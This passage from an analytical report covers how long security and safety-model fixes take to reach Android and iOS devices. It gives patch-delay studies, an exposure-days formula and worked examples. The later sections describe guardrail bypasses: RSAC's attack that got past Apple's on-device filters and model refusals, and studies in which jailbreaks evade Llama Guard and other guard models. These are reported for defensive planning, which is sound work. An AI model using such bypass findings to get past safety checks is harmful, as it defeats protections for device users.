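| Acar and colleagues | Samsung, monthly support | Patch level to firmware | 25 days (average) |
| Acar and colleagues | Samsung, quarterly support | Patch level to firmware | 42 days (average) |
| Acar and colleagues | Samsung, twice-yearly support | Patch level to firmware | 62 days (average) |
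| Acar and colleagues | Xiaomi | Patch level to firmware | 32 days (average) |
| Acar and colleagues | Oppo | Patch level to firmware | 35 days (average) |

The two studies found similar delays for well-supported phones, 24 and 25 days. The older figure understates the delay for a fleet with many ageing or cheap phones. For some Samsung models, the delay reached 300 days while Samsung still listed them as supported.

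The table omits Google's Pixels because Acar and colleagues found that these phones received every monthly update without delay. That may no longer be true of older Pixels. Android Central's *Google's February Android update confirms a big shift for older Pixels* reports that the February 2026 update skipped the Pixel 6 and Pixel 7, although Google said the phones would still meet its security requirements.

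Part of Samsung's delay comes from the number of versions it has to prepare. Acar and colleagues estimate that one Samsung security update needs about 20,000 variants, counting every combination of model, country and carrier. The delay also varies by country. Samsung phones on monthly support in the five best-served countries, which include Luxembourg and India, waited about 20 days and received 38 or 39 updates over roughly three years. In the five worst-served countries, all in Latin America and the Caribbean, they waited about 50 days and received 15 to 17 updates over almost the same period.

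Samsung listed the Galaxy Z Fold3 for monthly updates, but when Acar and colleagues checked, four variants for US carriers had received none for almost ten months. Someone who relied on Samsung's list would have counted these phones as up to date.

Studies differ on how much carriers affect update delays. Jones and colleagues found large differences between carriers, while Acar and colleagues found that updates reached carrier-branded Samsung phones only three days later than others, after 29 days rather than 26. Worldwide averages may hide differences between carriers, because slow and fast ones can cancel out. For a particular fleet, it's safer to check each large carrier than to apply a general correction.

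*Unveiling the Global Landscape of Android Security Updates* (Deng, Acar and colleagues, 2026) extended the records to 567,000 updates from 2014 to 2024, covering 904 devices and six makers in 98 countries, and again found notable differences in timing between makers, device types and regions. Microsoft examined the 100 phone models that organisations most often enrol in Intune, its device-management service. Most had an update available in the month of the bulletin or the month after, but companies probably buy better-supported phones than the public does.

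All of this evidence is skewed towards makers that publish their updates. *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou* (2024), a study of flaws in phone chips, covered 38 makers that had released a phone since the start of 2022. Only four, Samsung, Google, Tecno and Fairphone, published complete update histories on their websites. The delays for smaller brands are largely unknown and could well be longer.

These figures also omit the time before a fix appears in a bulletin. If the SQLite fix took the typical five weeks to get from the bulletin to a phone, it would have arrived about 374 days after SQLite's developers wrote it, and a study like that of Jones and colleagues would have recorded only the last 35 days. Update lag starts even earlier, when someone discovers the weakness.

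### Treble and Mainline

Google has tried to shorten this process by restructuring Android. Project Treble, introduced with Android 8, separates hardware-specific code from the rest of the system, so a phone maker can update Android with less reworking of the chip maker's code.

Jones and colleagues found that updates for Treble phones came after 19 days on average, compared with 26 for other phones. They found no link between a model's age and its delay, so the gap is unlikely to be because Treble phones are newer. Makers and carriers still had to test each update for Treble phones. They typically spent less than a week testing a security update and more than six weeks on an update with other changes.

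Project Mainline, which started with Android 10, goes further by turning some parts of Android into modules that Google can update through Google Play, without new firmware from the phone maker or approval from the carrier. Acar and colleagues counted 25 of these modules. Jones and colleagues could not measure how quickly these "Google Play system updates" arrived, because installing one does not change a phone's build number.

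A phone maker can still hold Mainline updates back. Samsung did so in late 2025, when it began to distribute One UI 8, its version of Android 16. Samsung told heise online (*For Galaxy S25 and more*) that it ships only software it has verified when it launches new devices or major updates, and that it had suspended Google's updates "to avoid potential issues". When Samsung resumed them in February 2026, the outlet's own Galaxy S24 jumped from the September 2025 version to the January 2026 version. Similar pauses occurred at the end of 2022 and 2023, according to heise online's *Samsung Galaxy*.

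Samsung has reason to be cautious, since a faulty module could disrupt a major release on millions of phones. But the pauses can leave a Galaxy owner with a new system and months-old modules. Owners of other phones can fall behind too. Android Authority's *Samsung explains why your Galaxy phone sits on outdated Google Play System* (2026) notes that these updates don't always download automatically, and that owners often have to start them from a separate menu.

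### The move to quarterly bulletins

For ten years, each of Google's monthly bulletins contained whatever fixes were ready. In 2025, Google switched to what it calls the Risk-Based Update System, under which monthly bulletins contain only fixes for high-risk flaws, such as those that attackers already exploit. Google publishes most other fixes in March, June, September or December. A flaw rated "critical" does not automatically count as high-risk, because that category depends on the actual threat.

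According to Android Authority, the intended benefit is that phone makers have fewer patches to merge and test each month, so they may ship the important ones more regularly and to more phones. Google told the outlet that it prioritises "fixing and patching the highest-risk ones first".

GrapheneOS objected that the larger quarterly bulletins give phone makers several months' notice instead of one month's. Tens of thousands of engineers at dozens of companies can read the private bulletins, so details could leak to attackers long before most phones have the fix. Android Authority calls this a hypothetical risk. Even without a leak, many fixes now wait longer to be published. If Google finishes fixes at an even rate through the year, the average wait rises from about 15 days to about 45.

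Phones on quarterly support may lose little if their makers follow Google's calendar. Phones that used to get every monthly bulletin lose more, unless their makers ship the patches early, which Google allows. According to GrapheneOS, only Pixels, Samsung's flagship phones and phones running GrapheneOS get any of the patches early.

The change also affects how to read new studies of patch delays. The extra month falls before the bulletin, a period that neither Jones and colleagues nor Acar and colleagues counted. A study that repeated their methods in 2026 could therefore find that phone makers had become faster, even if owners were waiting longer for each fix.

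The first bulletins matched the plan. Google listed no flaws in July 2025, six in August and 119 in September. It fixed 107 in December, according to HotHardware's *Google Fixes 107 Android Vulnerabilities In Major Security Update*, and one in May 2026, according to heise online's *Patchday*. The Japanese software news site 窓の杜 reported 180 for September 2026 and 25 for October in *2026年10月のAndroidセキュリティ情報が公開* (2026).

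*Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports more than 200 fixes in a month that should have had a small bulletin. One possible reason is the number of flaws that AI models now find, which GrapheneOS says has overwhelmed Google. A maker that planned its testing around four large bulletins a year had to handle a fifth.

### Fewer fixes for older Android versions

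In mid-2026, GrapheneOS also reported that Google was cutting back the fixes it prepares for older versions of Android. Until then, Google had adapted fixes for high and critical flaws to about three earlier yearly releases. GrapheneOS says Google told phone makers that when Google finds a flaw itself, it will adapt the fix only if it is critical and addresses an imminent risk, and only for the two newest releases, Android 16 and 17. Flaws that outsiders report would still get fixes back to Android 14. GrapheneOS says Google now finds the vast majority of flaws itself, so this exception would cover only a small share of them.

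The report comes only from GrapheneOS. CyberInsider's *GrapheneOS says Google will cut security backports for older Android releases* repeats the account without independently confirming it. GrapheneOS also has an interest in the comparison, since its statement recommends its own system or iOS to people who want basic security patches. But it works with phone makers and has access to patches before publication, so it is in a position to know.

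Readers can check GrapheneOS's claim against Google's bulletins, which list the Android versions for which Google has updated the code. In March 2026, for example, the Android Open Source Project (2026) listed a fix for one high-severity flaw in Android 14, 15 and 16, and a fix for a critical flaw only in a recent edition of Android 16. If the claim is right, entries for Android 14 and 15 should become rare. A single missing entry is weak evidence, because an older version may not contain the flaw.

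The cut would affect the 30% of active Android devices that ran version 14 or 15 in October 2026. These devices would lose most of the fixes they used to get, unless their makers adapted the fixes at their own expense. Another 43.6% of devices ran version 13 or older, which had already lost Google's regular fixes, and 26.4% ran version 16 or 17.

### How many phones run the newest system

Those shares come from Google's count of active devices, which it publishes in Android Studio, its tool for app developers. *Android 17 is barely making a dent* (Sharma, 2026) reports the latest figures, and *Android 17 běží jen na 1 % mobilů* (Kurfürst, 2026) dates them to 19 October. Apple publishes a similar count for iPhones. The table compares the two counts by time since each system's release.

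| System | Date of count | Time since release | Share of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android 16 | 1 December 2025 | 6 months | 7.5% |
| Android 16 or 17 | 19 October 2026 | 16 months after Android 16 | 26.4% |
| Android 17 | 19 October 2026 | 4 months | 1% |
| iOS 26 | 12 February 2026 | 5 months | 66% of all iPhones |
| iOS 26 | 7 June 2026 | 9 months | 79% of all iPhones |

iOS 26 reached two thirds of iPhones in less time than Android 16 took to reach a tenth of Android devices. Apple releases a new system for all supported iPhones on the same day. Google releases one for Pixels, and the other makers then prepare their own versions. Pixels got Android 17 in June 2026, but Samsung and other large makers had only recently begun to distribute it widely when Google's count came out, according to the Serbian news item *Android 17 koristi svega 1% uređaja, pokazuju najnoviji Google podaci*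 (2026). Most owners without Android 17 had probably not refused it.

Jones and colleagues saw the same pattern with Android 10 in 2019. None of the four US carriers released an Android 10 upgrade until more than 100 days after Google did. Once AT&T and T-Mobile offered it for Samsung's Galaxy S10 phones, the devices in the study that upgraded took about eight days on average. The companies therefore accounted for much more of the delay than the owners did, for both security patches and new Android versions.

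A version's share can rise without any phone being updated. A new phone that comes with Android 16 raises that version's share, and so does discarding an old phone running an earlier version. The growth from 7.5% to 26.4% therefore includes both updates and ordinary replacement, and the counts can't show how much came from each.

Each count also leaves devices out. Google has traditionally counted devices that use its Play Store, which excludes Meta's Quest headsets and many phones in China. Apple counts devices that made an App Store transaction on the day of the count, so it misses unused devices. Apple's figure for all iPhones includes models too old for iOS 26, so a higher share of the iPhones that could install it had done so.

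Main version numbers also leave out smaller updates. The 79% includes iPhones still on iOS 26.0 as well as those on 26.4, which has the newer language model. An Android 14 phone may have recent security patches or have had none for two years. *Google Warns Over 1 Billion Android Phones Are Now at Risk* (Jungco, 2026) reports that more than 40% of Android devices no longer receive security updates, close to the 42% that ran Android 12 or older in December 2025. The estimate is reasonable, but some phones with newer versions have also lost their maker's support.

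Walker (2026), in *Survey says nearly 3 in 5 readers are already on Android 17*, asked readers of Android Authority which version they used. Of about 870 who answered, 58% had Android 17, compared with 1% in Google's latest count. Rollouts between the count and the poll explain part of the gap, but the sample was also unrepresentative, because people who read Android news tend to own recent phones and update them. If an app's users resemble those readers, its version figures and the public ones will differ too much for either to be used in place of the other.

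### What carries over to safety models

How much of this record applies to a safety model depends on how the model is delivered. The iOS figures are a good starting point for a safeguard that comes with the iPhone's operating system. Updates to Apple's local language model probably reach phones faster than those figures suggest, since only recent iPhones can run it and their owners are likely to update sooner. A fix will reach phones more slowly than the figures suggest if it comes in a later release such as iOS 26.4.

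The patch studies apply almost directly to a safeguard in an Android phone's firmware. A maker could start with about 25, 42 or 62 days, depending on the phone's support schedule, then add the time the owner takes to install the update and a correction for the region. These figures are optimistic if the fix includes a new model, because companies may treat the model as a feature and test it for six weeks instead of one, or hold it for the next Android version. If they hold it, the share of phones on each Android version is a better guide, and it implies a much longer wait.

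Google's system services SafetyCore and AICore are updated separately from the phone maker's firmware, so maker and carrier delays should not apply to them. Mainline is the nearest comparison, but nobody has published a measured delay for it. Samsung's pauses affected Google Play system updates, and it is unclear whether they would also delay SafetyCore or AICore. A developer who depends on either service could track its version number on a Galaxy phone during Samsung's next major release. Nano-v3 apparently took a year to reach the Pixel 9, which suggests that the slowest step may be Google's decision to support a phone.

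When a safety model ships inside an app, only the last part of the Android record applies. The 11-day median that Jones and colleagues found is a rough first guess, and it already includes a staged rollout of about two weeks. App updates may be faster because they don't require a restart, or slower if owners have switched off automatic updates or have no storage left. After one or two releases, the developer can replace the guess with its own figures.

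Delays in security patches are a poor guide to delays in models that an app downloads separately. An app may wait for Wi-Fi, free space and a charger before it downloads such a large file, and app-store statistics would not include that wait.

Neither patch study covered headsets. Apple and Meta update their headsets directly, without a carrier or a second manufacturer, so the delay before an update is available should be closer to that of iPhones and Pixels than to that of other Android phones. Owners could take longer to install updates on headsets than on phones, because a headset may go unused for weeks with an empty battery and can't download anything until someone charges it.

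## Calculating how long devices stay exposed

A version count shows how many devices lack a fix on one day. The risk also depends on how long they go without it. Exposed device-days combine the two. For example, 1,000 phones that lack a fix for 10 days add up to 10,000 exposed device-days, as do 100 phones that lack it for 100 days.

Qualys, which sells patching software, calls the same quantity Risk Mass in *The Broken Physics of Remediation*. It calculated the Risk Mass of Follina, a Windows flaw that attackers exploited through Word documents. An average organisation in its data had about 400 vulnerable computers and accumulated about 33,000 exposed computer-days. About 12,000 of those accumulated during the 30 days when attackers were using the flaw before it was publicly disclosed. Another 6,200 accumulated during the first rush of patching, and 14,600 during the long, slower period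 that followed.

### Four stages of update lag

Update lag has four stages, and it helps to time each one separately:

1. **Discovery** lasts from the day someone finds the weakness until the maker learns of it.
2. **Building** lasts until the maker has a working fix.
3. **Release** covers testing and approval, including any by phone makers and carriers, until devices can get the fix.
4. **Adoption** lasts until a given device runs it.

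During the first three stages, no device has the fix, so each day adds one exposed day per device. During adoption, the share of exposed devices falls.

### A formula for adoption

Two numbers give a rough description of adoption: the non-updating share, *u*, and the adoption half-life, *h*, which covers only the devices that do update. The share of devices still without the fix *t* days after release is then:

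*S*(*t*) = *u* + (1 − *u*) · 2^(−*t*/*h*)

If *u* is 20% and *h* is 10 days, 100% of devices lack the fix on day 0, 60% on day 10, 40% on day 20 and 30% on day 30. The share never falls below 20%.

The formula assumes that every device that will eventually update has the same chance of doing so each day. With a half-life of 11 days, that chance is about 6%. According to *Software Updates Strategies* (2022), Sarabi and colleagues made the same assumption when they modelled update delays for Chrome, Firefox, Thunderbird and Flash Player with a geometric distribution, which is the day-by-day version of the formula's curve.

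The average number of exposed days per device over a period of *T* days is the area under *S*(*t*). The constant part contributes *uT*. Since 2^(−*t*/*h*) equals e^(−*t* ln 2/*h*), its area from day 0 to day *T* is (*h*/ln 2)(1 − 2^(−*T*/*h*)). Together:

Average exposed days = *uT* + (1 − *u*)(*h*/ln 2)(1 − 2^(−*T*/*h*))

Over a long period the last bracket is close to 1, so devices that update are exposed for an average of *h*/ln 2 days, or about 1.44*h*. Devices that never update are exposed for all *T* days.

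### An example over 180 days

Suppose a maker has finished a fix and wants to compare the exposure over the next 180 days under two Android delivery routes, firmware and a system service.

For firmware, the example uses the medians that Jones and colleagues measured, 24 days of delay before release and 11 days for adoption. It sets the non-updating share at 42%, the share of devices on Android versions without security support in Google's count for December 2025, which Schoon reproduces in *Android 16 is on 7.5% of devices in latest distribution numbers update*.

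For the system service, the non-updating share is 5%. In the same count, 4.7% of devices ran a version older than Android 9, the oldest version SafetyCore supports. The 7-day half-life and the lack of any delay before release are both assumptions. Nobody has published a half-life measurement for this route.

| | Firmware | System service |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before release | 24 days | 0 days (assumed) |
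| Adoption half-life, *h* | 11 days | 7 days (assumed) |
| Non-updating share, *u* | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Exposed days per device before release | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| After release, from devices that never update | 0.42 × 156 = 65.5 | 0.05 × 180 = 9.0 |
| After release, from devices that do update | 0.58 × 15.9 = 9.2 | 0.95 × 10.1 = 9.6 |
| **Total** | **98.7** | **18.6** |

The firmware route gives about 99 exposed days per device, and the system-service route gives about 19. Devices that never update account for about 76 of the firmware route's 99 days, with about 10 from the first 24 days and about 66 from the 156 days after release.

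The 5% is probably too low because it assumes that every device with Android 9 or later eventually gets the update, including phones whose owners have disabled the service or rarely go online. The 42% is slightly out of date. By October 2026, 43.6% of devices ran versions that no longer received Google's regular fixes, which would raise the firmware total to 101.

Both totals leave out the time spent on discovery and building. If the maker counted those stages and they took 30 days, the totals over 210 days would be about 129 for the firmware route and 49 for the system service, a ratio of 2.6 instead of 5.3. A fast delivery route is less of an advantage when the maker takes a long time to produce the fix.

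### Whether to work on *h* or *u*

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the 180-day period.

| Change | Firmware | System service |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 days | 19 days |
| Halve *h* | 94 | 14 |
| Double *h* | 108 | 28 |
| Halve *u* | 69 | 14 |
| Double *u* | 158 | 27 |

For firmware, the share of phones that never update matters far more than how quickly owners install updates. Halving the install time would cut exposure by 5 days per device, while halving the share of phones without support would cut it by 29. Releasing the fix 12 days earlier would cut exposure by 7 days, because phones that never update don't benefit. For the system service, halving the install time or the non-updating share reduces exposure by about the same amount.

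Devices that never update account for more than half of the exposure after release when *uT* exceeds 1.44*h*(1 − *u*). This happens when *u* is above 9% in the firmware example and above about 5% in the system-service example.

Adoption speed matters more over a short period. In the first 14 days after a firmware release, the average device is exposed for 11.3 days. Halving *h* would reduce that by 1.6 days, compared with only 1.0 day for halving *u*. A maker that expects most attacks within two weeks therefore has reason to speed up adoption, even if many old phones will never get the fix.

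### Why medians do not add up

It is tempting to add the 24-day and 11-day medians and conclude that a typical phone gets a fix after 35 days. But the median of a total can be very different from the sum of the medians, as these three imaginary phones show:

| Phone | Wait for the release | Wait for the owner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 days | 60 days | 70 days |
| B | 20 days | 5 days | 25 days |
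| C | 90 days | 10 days | 100 days |
| Median | 20 days | 10 days | 70 days |
| Average | 40 days | 25 days | 65 days |

The two medians add up to 30 days, yet the median phone waits 70. Averages do add up.

The 24-day median from Jones and colleagues is calculated across carrier announcements, so a rarely sold model counts as much as a popular one, while their 11-day median is calculated across individual phones. For the exposure calculation, a maker should use the average delay before release, weighted by the number of devices. The example uses the 24-day median instead, which is probably lower than the true average because a few very late releases raise an average much more than a median.

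### How real adoption curves differ

The formula implies that, among devices that update, the average delay is 1.44 times the median. Jones and colleagues found an average of 15.1 days and a median of 11, a ratio of 1.37, so the formula gives nearly the right exposure for those phones. But it gets the timing wrong. With *h* = 11, it predicts that 59% would have updated by day 14 and 72% by day 20, while the observed figures were about 70% and 85%. One reason is the staged rollout, which makes many phones eligible at once instead of giving each the same chance of updating every day.

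The ratio of average to median can be much higher on company computers and servers. For Spring4Shell, a flaw in software for web applications, Qualys reports an average of 266 days and a median of 49, a ratio of 5.4. Using that median in the formula would greatly underestimate the exposure.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives another comparison, using Qualys' data on flaws that attackers were known to exploit. The median time to fix one was 9 days, and 9% remained in the long tail. With those inputs, the formula gives about 20% still open on day 28, while the measured figure for 2025 was 35%. Part of the difference may come from the starting dates, since the 9 days start when a flaw is detected on a machine and the 28 days start when a US government agency lists the flaw as exploited.

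*The Attack of the Clones*, by Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, measured patching on 8.4 million Windows computers over five years. It used data from Symantec's security products to follow 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten programs. The table gives medians across each program's fixes.

| Program | Days until half the vulnerable computers had the fix | Days until 90% had it | Share of fixes that reached 90% |
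|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 15 | 246 | 93% |
| Thunderbird | 27 | 129 | 35% |
| Firefox | 36 | 179 | 39% |
| Word | 79 | 799 | 50% |
| Safari | 123 | 651 | 23% |
| Adobe Reader | 188 | 219 | 13% |
| Opera | 228 | – | 0% |
| Flash Player | 247 | 689 | 5% |
| QuickTime | 268 | 997 | 7% |
| Wireshark | – | – | 0% |

The 90% column includes only the fixes that reached 90% of computers, which makes programs such as Adobe Reader look better than they are. Across all ten programs, just over a quarter of fixes reached 95% of computers during the study.

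The second column includes computers that never updated, so it is not the adoption half-life *h*. The two can differ widely. In the firmware example, *h* is 11 days, but it takes 31 days from release for half of all phones to have the fix. Readers who take a half-life from a published study should check which devices it covers.

Chrome's curve also shows that devices that never update can be hard to distinguish from those that update very late. If every copy had the same daily chance of updating, a fix that reached half of them in 15 days would have reached 90% in 50. It took 246 days to reach 90% and 447 to reach 95%. Some computers updated quickly and others slowly, with no clear point at which updating stopped. It is reasonable to count a device that updates on day 400 as non-updating in a calculation over 180 days, but not to include it in *u* in a calculation over two years.

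Automatic updates shortened the time needed to reach half the computers from 41 days to 27. The type of user also made a difference. Updates reached half the computers with tools that security analysts use in 18 days, compared with 45 days for all users.

Adoption can also speed up again after it has slowed. Nappa and colleagues describe Rescorla's earlier study of a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, in which many servers got the fix after the flaw became public and many more after a worm began to exploit it. Rescorla found an overall half-life of 6.3 days. Ramos found half-lives of 20 to 30 days for flaws that attackers could exploit remotely, but no decline for some patches.

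Some models leave out the non-updating share. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) uses a simple exponential curve with a half-life of about 100 days, while noting that some systems may never get a patch. Over 180 days, this curve gives 103 exposed days per device, almost the same as the firmware example. Over a year, it gives 133, compared with 176 for the firmware example. Because two curves can give similar estimates over one period and very different ones over a longer period, a maker needs to estimate *u* and *h* separately.

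In *The Lifetime of Android API vulnerabilities* (2015), Thomas, Beresford and colleagues added a waiting period before the decline in devices still on older Android versions. In their best fit, no devices adopted a new version for 81 days, and then the share without that version or a newer one halved about every 265 days. Half of all devices would have the version or a newer one after 346 days, and 95% after 1,230. They warned that individual versions differed systematically from this average.

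They also used the curve to forecast that 95% of devices would have a particular fix by January 2018. Carter, Thomas and Beresford, in *The lifetime of an Android API vulnerability*, later found that devices had passed 95% in May 2017, seven months early. That is a good result for a forecast made nearly three years ahead. But version shares also reflect phone replacement, so estimating how quickly existing phones receive a fix requires data on individual phones.

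### From exposure to harm

An exposed device suffers no harm unless someone tries the attack and it works. The extra harm caused by the missing fix is:

Extra harm = exposed device-days × attempts per device per day × (success rate without the fix − success rate with it) × harm per success

Suppose a million phones use a model that warns of scam messages, and scammers have found a wording it misses. Each phone receives one message with this wording every 1,000 days. These messages succeed 40% of the time on phones without the fix and 5% of the time on phones with it. Each success costs the victim $200.

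At 98.7 exposed days per phone, the firmware route produces 98.7 million exposed device-days and 98,700 attempts. The missing fix causes 35% of these to succeed, which adds about 34,500 successful scams and costs $6.9 million. The system-service route adds about 6,500 successful scams and costs $1.3 million. These rates are invented, and in practice they will be much less certain than the exposure. If attempts could be ten times rarer or more common than the maker thinks, the harm could also be ten times lower or higher than estimated.

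Data on attempted attacks is scarce. Thomas and colleagues measured something close to it for one Android flaw, which let web content inside an app run code on the phone. They found that people with outdated phones opened vulnerable apps 1.4 times a day on average. Each launch gave an attacker only an opportunity, since the attacker still had to control the network or supply a malicious advert. Nappa and colleagues also stress that an unpatched computer may have other defences.

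The rate of attempts also changes over time. Nappa and colleagues found that a median of 86% of vulnerable computers were still unpatched when the first known exploit appeared. If attacks peak then, the early days should count for more than they do in the average exposure. Government-linked groups exploited Follina first and ransomware groups joined in later, so computers that were still unpatched by then faced a wider range of attackers. A maker with enough data can multiply the number of devices exposed each day by the number of attempts that day and add up the results.

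The formula also assumes that attempts are independent of updating, which is false when owners avoid an update to keep a jailbreak working. In that case the maker should estimate attempts separately for devices with and without the fix.

### Counting the right devices

The 42% in the firmware example is a share of all Android devices in Google's count. Most old phones do not run a local language model, so a jailbreak for Gemini Nano cannot affect them.

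Suppose that only 200,000 of a million phones run the model, and that 5% of those will never update. With the same 24-day delay and 11-day half-life, the 200,000 phones are exposed for an average of about 47 days each, or 9.4 million device-days in total. A maker that assumed 42% of all million phones would never update would get 98.7 million device-days, more than ten times the correct figure.

The opposite mistake is possible with a safety model that protects a phone's owner from outsiders. If an old phone cannot run the nudity check, the flaw in the check does not affect it, but its owner has no protection either. These phones belong in a separate count of uncovered devices. Leaving them out would make the fleet look safer than it is, and including them in *u* would suggest that they had a safeguard that went out of date.

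How much people use a device also affects its exposure. Nappa and colleagues contrast their Chrome results with an earlier study of visits to Google's servers, in which 97% of active copies had a new version within 21 days. Their data included copies that people had installed but hardly used. A phone in a drawer receives no scam messages, so for that threat the maker should count only days on which people use the phone. But it should not assume that all old copies are harmless. Nappa and colleagues showed that an attacker could make a computer open an outdated copy of Adobe Reader even when a current one was installed.

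Published counts may not match either definition. Google bases its version shares on a seven-day period, according to Schoon, so a phone that goes online once a month will often be missing from the count.

### What to log

A maker can estimate *u* and *h* without seeing any prompts, messages or pictures. Jones and colleagues had only four fields for each request: the date, a hashed account identifier, a text string with the phone model and build number, and the country. They could not determine exact update dates because people opened the app too rarely, and they could not separate the owner's delay from the delay caused by the staged rollout.

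A maker designing its own log can avoid both problems. In addition to the versions in the inventory, each device could send:

- a random identifier for the installation, unconnected to the owner's account, so that the maker can follow one device over time;
- the dates on which the fix became available to that device, finished downloading and started running;
- a general reason for any failure, such as no storage, no Wi-Fi or an unsupported system version;
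- whether the local model is present and switched on;
- the number of days on which the safety model ran since the last report.

The second item lets the maker separate the rollout delay from the owner's delay, and the last two give the right denominator. A daily background report would show the update date more precisely than a report sent only when someone opens the app. Country and phone model together can identify a person with a rare phone, so the maker should combine small groups and delete the identifiers once it has the curve.

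To estimate *u* and *h*, the maker plots the share of devices without the fix for each day after release. If the share falls from 100% to 60% in a week and levels off at 20% after two months, *u* is about 20%. The gap above that level halved from 80 points on day 0 to 40 on day 7, so *h* is about 7 days. Repeating this for several releases will show how much *u* and *h* vary.

When a device stops reporting, nobody knows whether it updated. Nappa and colleagues handled such devices with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics that accounts for patients who leave a study early. Suppose 100 devices need a fix. In the first week 40 install it, and then 10 of the others go silent. Of the 50 unpatched devices still reporting, 10 install it in the second week. The estimator multiplies the share that stayed unpatched in each week, 60% × 80%, to estimate that 48% still lack the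 fix. Counting the silent devices as unpatched would give 50%, and dropping them from the start would give 44%.

The method assumes that silent devices update at the same rate as the others. Phones without power or a connection can't update, so the maker should also calculate *u* with every silent device counted as unpatched, and report both figures.

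## Responding when a new attack appears

A company can quickly fix a model on its own servers after a new attack. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese security company Sangfor repairs its safety model within 16 to 24 hours of confirming a new attack. When researchers found a way around the safeguards on Apple's local model, the fix took 160 days.

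Wherever a safeguard runs, its maker has to learn of the attack, reproduce it, judge how serious it is, collect examples, retrain the model or add a rule, test the result and release it. If the safeguard runs on users' devices, the maker also has to reproduce the attack on every version in use and compress the new model to fit the device.

### Apple's 160 days

*Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, from the security conference organiser RSAC, describes the Apple case. RSAC's researchers wrote prompts that got past Apple's input and output filters and the model's own refusals, and made the model produce a result the attacker chose. The attack succeeded on 76 of 100 test prompts.

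| Date | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | RSAC reports the bypass to Apple | 0 |
| 11 February 2026 | Apple releases iOS 26.3, without the fix | 119 |
| 24 March 2026 | Apple releases iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, with the fix | 160 |
| April 2026 | RSAC publishes its findings | 168 or more |

RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and more than a million people were already using apps the attack could affect. An attacker might have accessed any data those apps could use, such as health records or family videos. SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack* repeats the estimate but adds no independent count.

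The estimate is rough because RSAC counted App Store reviews for the apps that Apple had named as using the local model, then assumed that 0.5% to 5% of customers write a review. That tenfold difference is enough to explain the whole range. Including apps that Apple had not named would raise the total. Over the 160 days before anyone could install the fix, 100,000 to a million users add up to 16 million to 160 million user-days of exposure.

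RSAC said it had seen no evidence that attackers used the bypass, but prompts to the local model stay on the phone, so attacks could have gone unnoticed.

It is not publicly known how Apple divided the 160 days between building, testing and waiting for a suitable release. Apple had earlier opportunities to ship a fix in iOS 26.3, released almost four months after the report (*About the security content of iOS 26.3 and iPadOS 26.3*, 2026), and in iOS 26.3.1, which followed before 26.4. Version 26.4 also brought a new local model, so Apple may have held the fix back to ship the two together.

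Owners had little reason to install the fix quickly. Apple's *About iOS 26 Updates* describes version 26.4 as adding a playlist generator and eight new emoji, among other things. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.4 and iPadOS 26.4* (2026) lists dozens of security flaws, but no entry mentions the local model or credits RSAC. An IT department that used these notes to decide which updates were urgent would not have known about the bypass.

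Nobody outside Apple can tell how many devices stayed on versions 26.0 to 26.3, because its public figures count all of iOS 26 together.

### How safety models handle unfamiliar attacks

*DARWIN* (2026) points out that developers train the best-known safety models on fixed collections of examples, so Apple's filters are not unusual in failing against a new attack.

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 100 harmful requests in plain language, and it caught 72%. When they disguised the same requests with three published jailbreak methods, it caught 50%, 20% and 12%, depending on the method.

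*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten safety models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. For IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2, with 5 billion parameters, the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Young suspects that some models had seen the public prompts in training. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many were disguised as academic or business requests.

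The Llama Guard models in Young's test, including the 1-billion-parameter one, caught between 4.5% and 21.8% of the harmful prompts. These figures probably understate how well the models work. More than half of the prompts labelled harmful came from what appears to be the same online collection that Piet and colleagues relabelled. They found that many of its entries were not general-purpose jailbreaks, and that most of the actual jailbreaks were templates with no harmful request in them. A safety model that lets such a template through has not necessarily made a mistake.

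Small models seem to go out of date faster. With one false block allowed per hundred harmless prompts, Piet and colleagues' frozen 3-billion-parameter detector caught 98.0% of the later jailbreaks, while one a third of that size caught 93.5%.

Most of those jailbreaks were variations on familiar ones. When the researchers tried two kinds of machine-generated attack that were absent from their data, even the detector they retrained every week caught only 10% of the successful attacks of one kind and 14% of the other. A maker should therefore expect some kinds of attack to get past a safety model almost every time, however well it scores on older tests.

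### Learning of the attack

Sangfor finds many new attacks by looking at what its customers' users type. Its system measures how far each conversation is from the ten most similar examples in the training data, then groups the most unusual conversations. When a group reaches 30 members, staff examine it.

A phone could calculate the same score, but only for its owner's prompts. If 30 people each received one strange message, no single phone would have a group to report. Google also keeps no record of prompts or answers in AICore, so it cannot search past traffic for a newly discovered attack.

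The maker therefore depends on people to report new attacks. Apple's *logFeedbackAttachment(sentiment:issues:desiredOutput:)* documents a function that app developers can use to package a session with the local model and send it in as feedback. *Foundation Models*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, advises including the full transcript, because without it Apple "can hardly take any action".

This channel is better at finding false blocks than attacks. A developer whose app stops working has a good reason to send a transcript, but an attacker has none, and a victim may not realise that anything happened. A maker that relied only on this feedback would hear mostly that its filters were too strict, and might loosen them while an attack was spreading.

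Makers can partly compensate by searching places where people share jailbreaks, such as Reddit and Discord. Piet and colleagues built a test that can pick out new jailbreaks. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it came with, combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, and counts how many kinds of harmful answer result. The test caught 51% of the successful attacks of one machine-generated kind and 79% of another.

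On a server, the operator can run this test on live traffic. A device maker can run it on prompts from public forums, its own testers and paid bug hunters, but will miss attacks that people keep to themselves.

### Reproducing it and judging how serious it is

A server operator usually has one current version to test, but a device maker has to try the attack on each combination of system version, hardware and language in its inventory. For this reason, *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, another thread on Apple's forum, advises developers to include the language setting in their reports.

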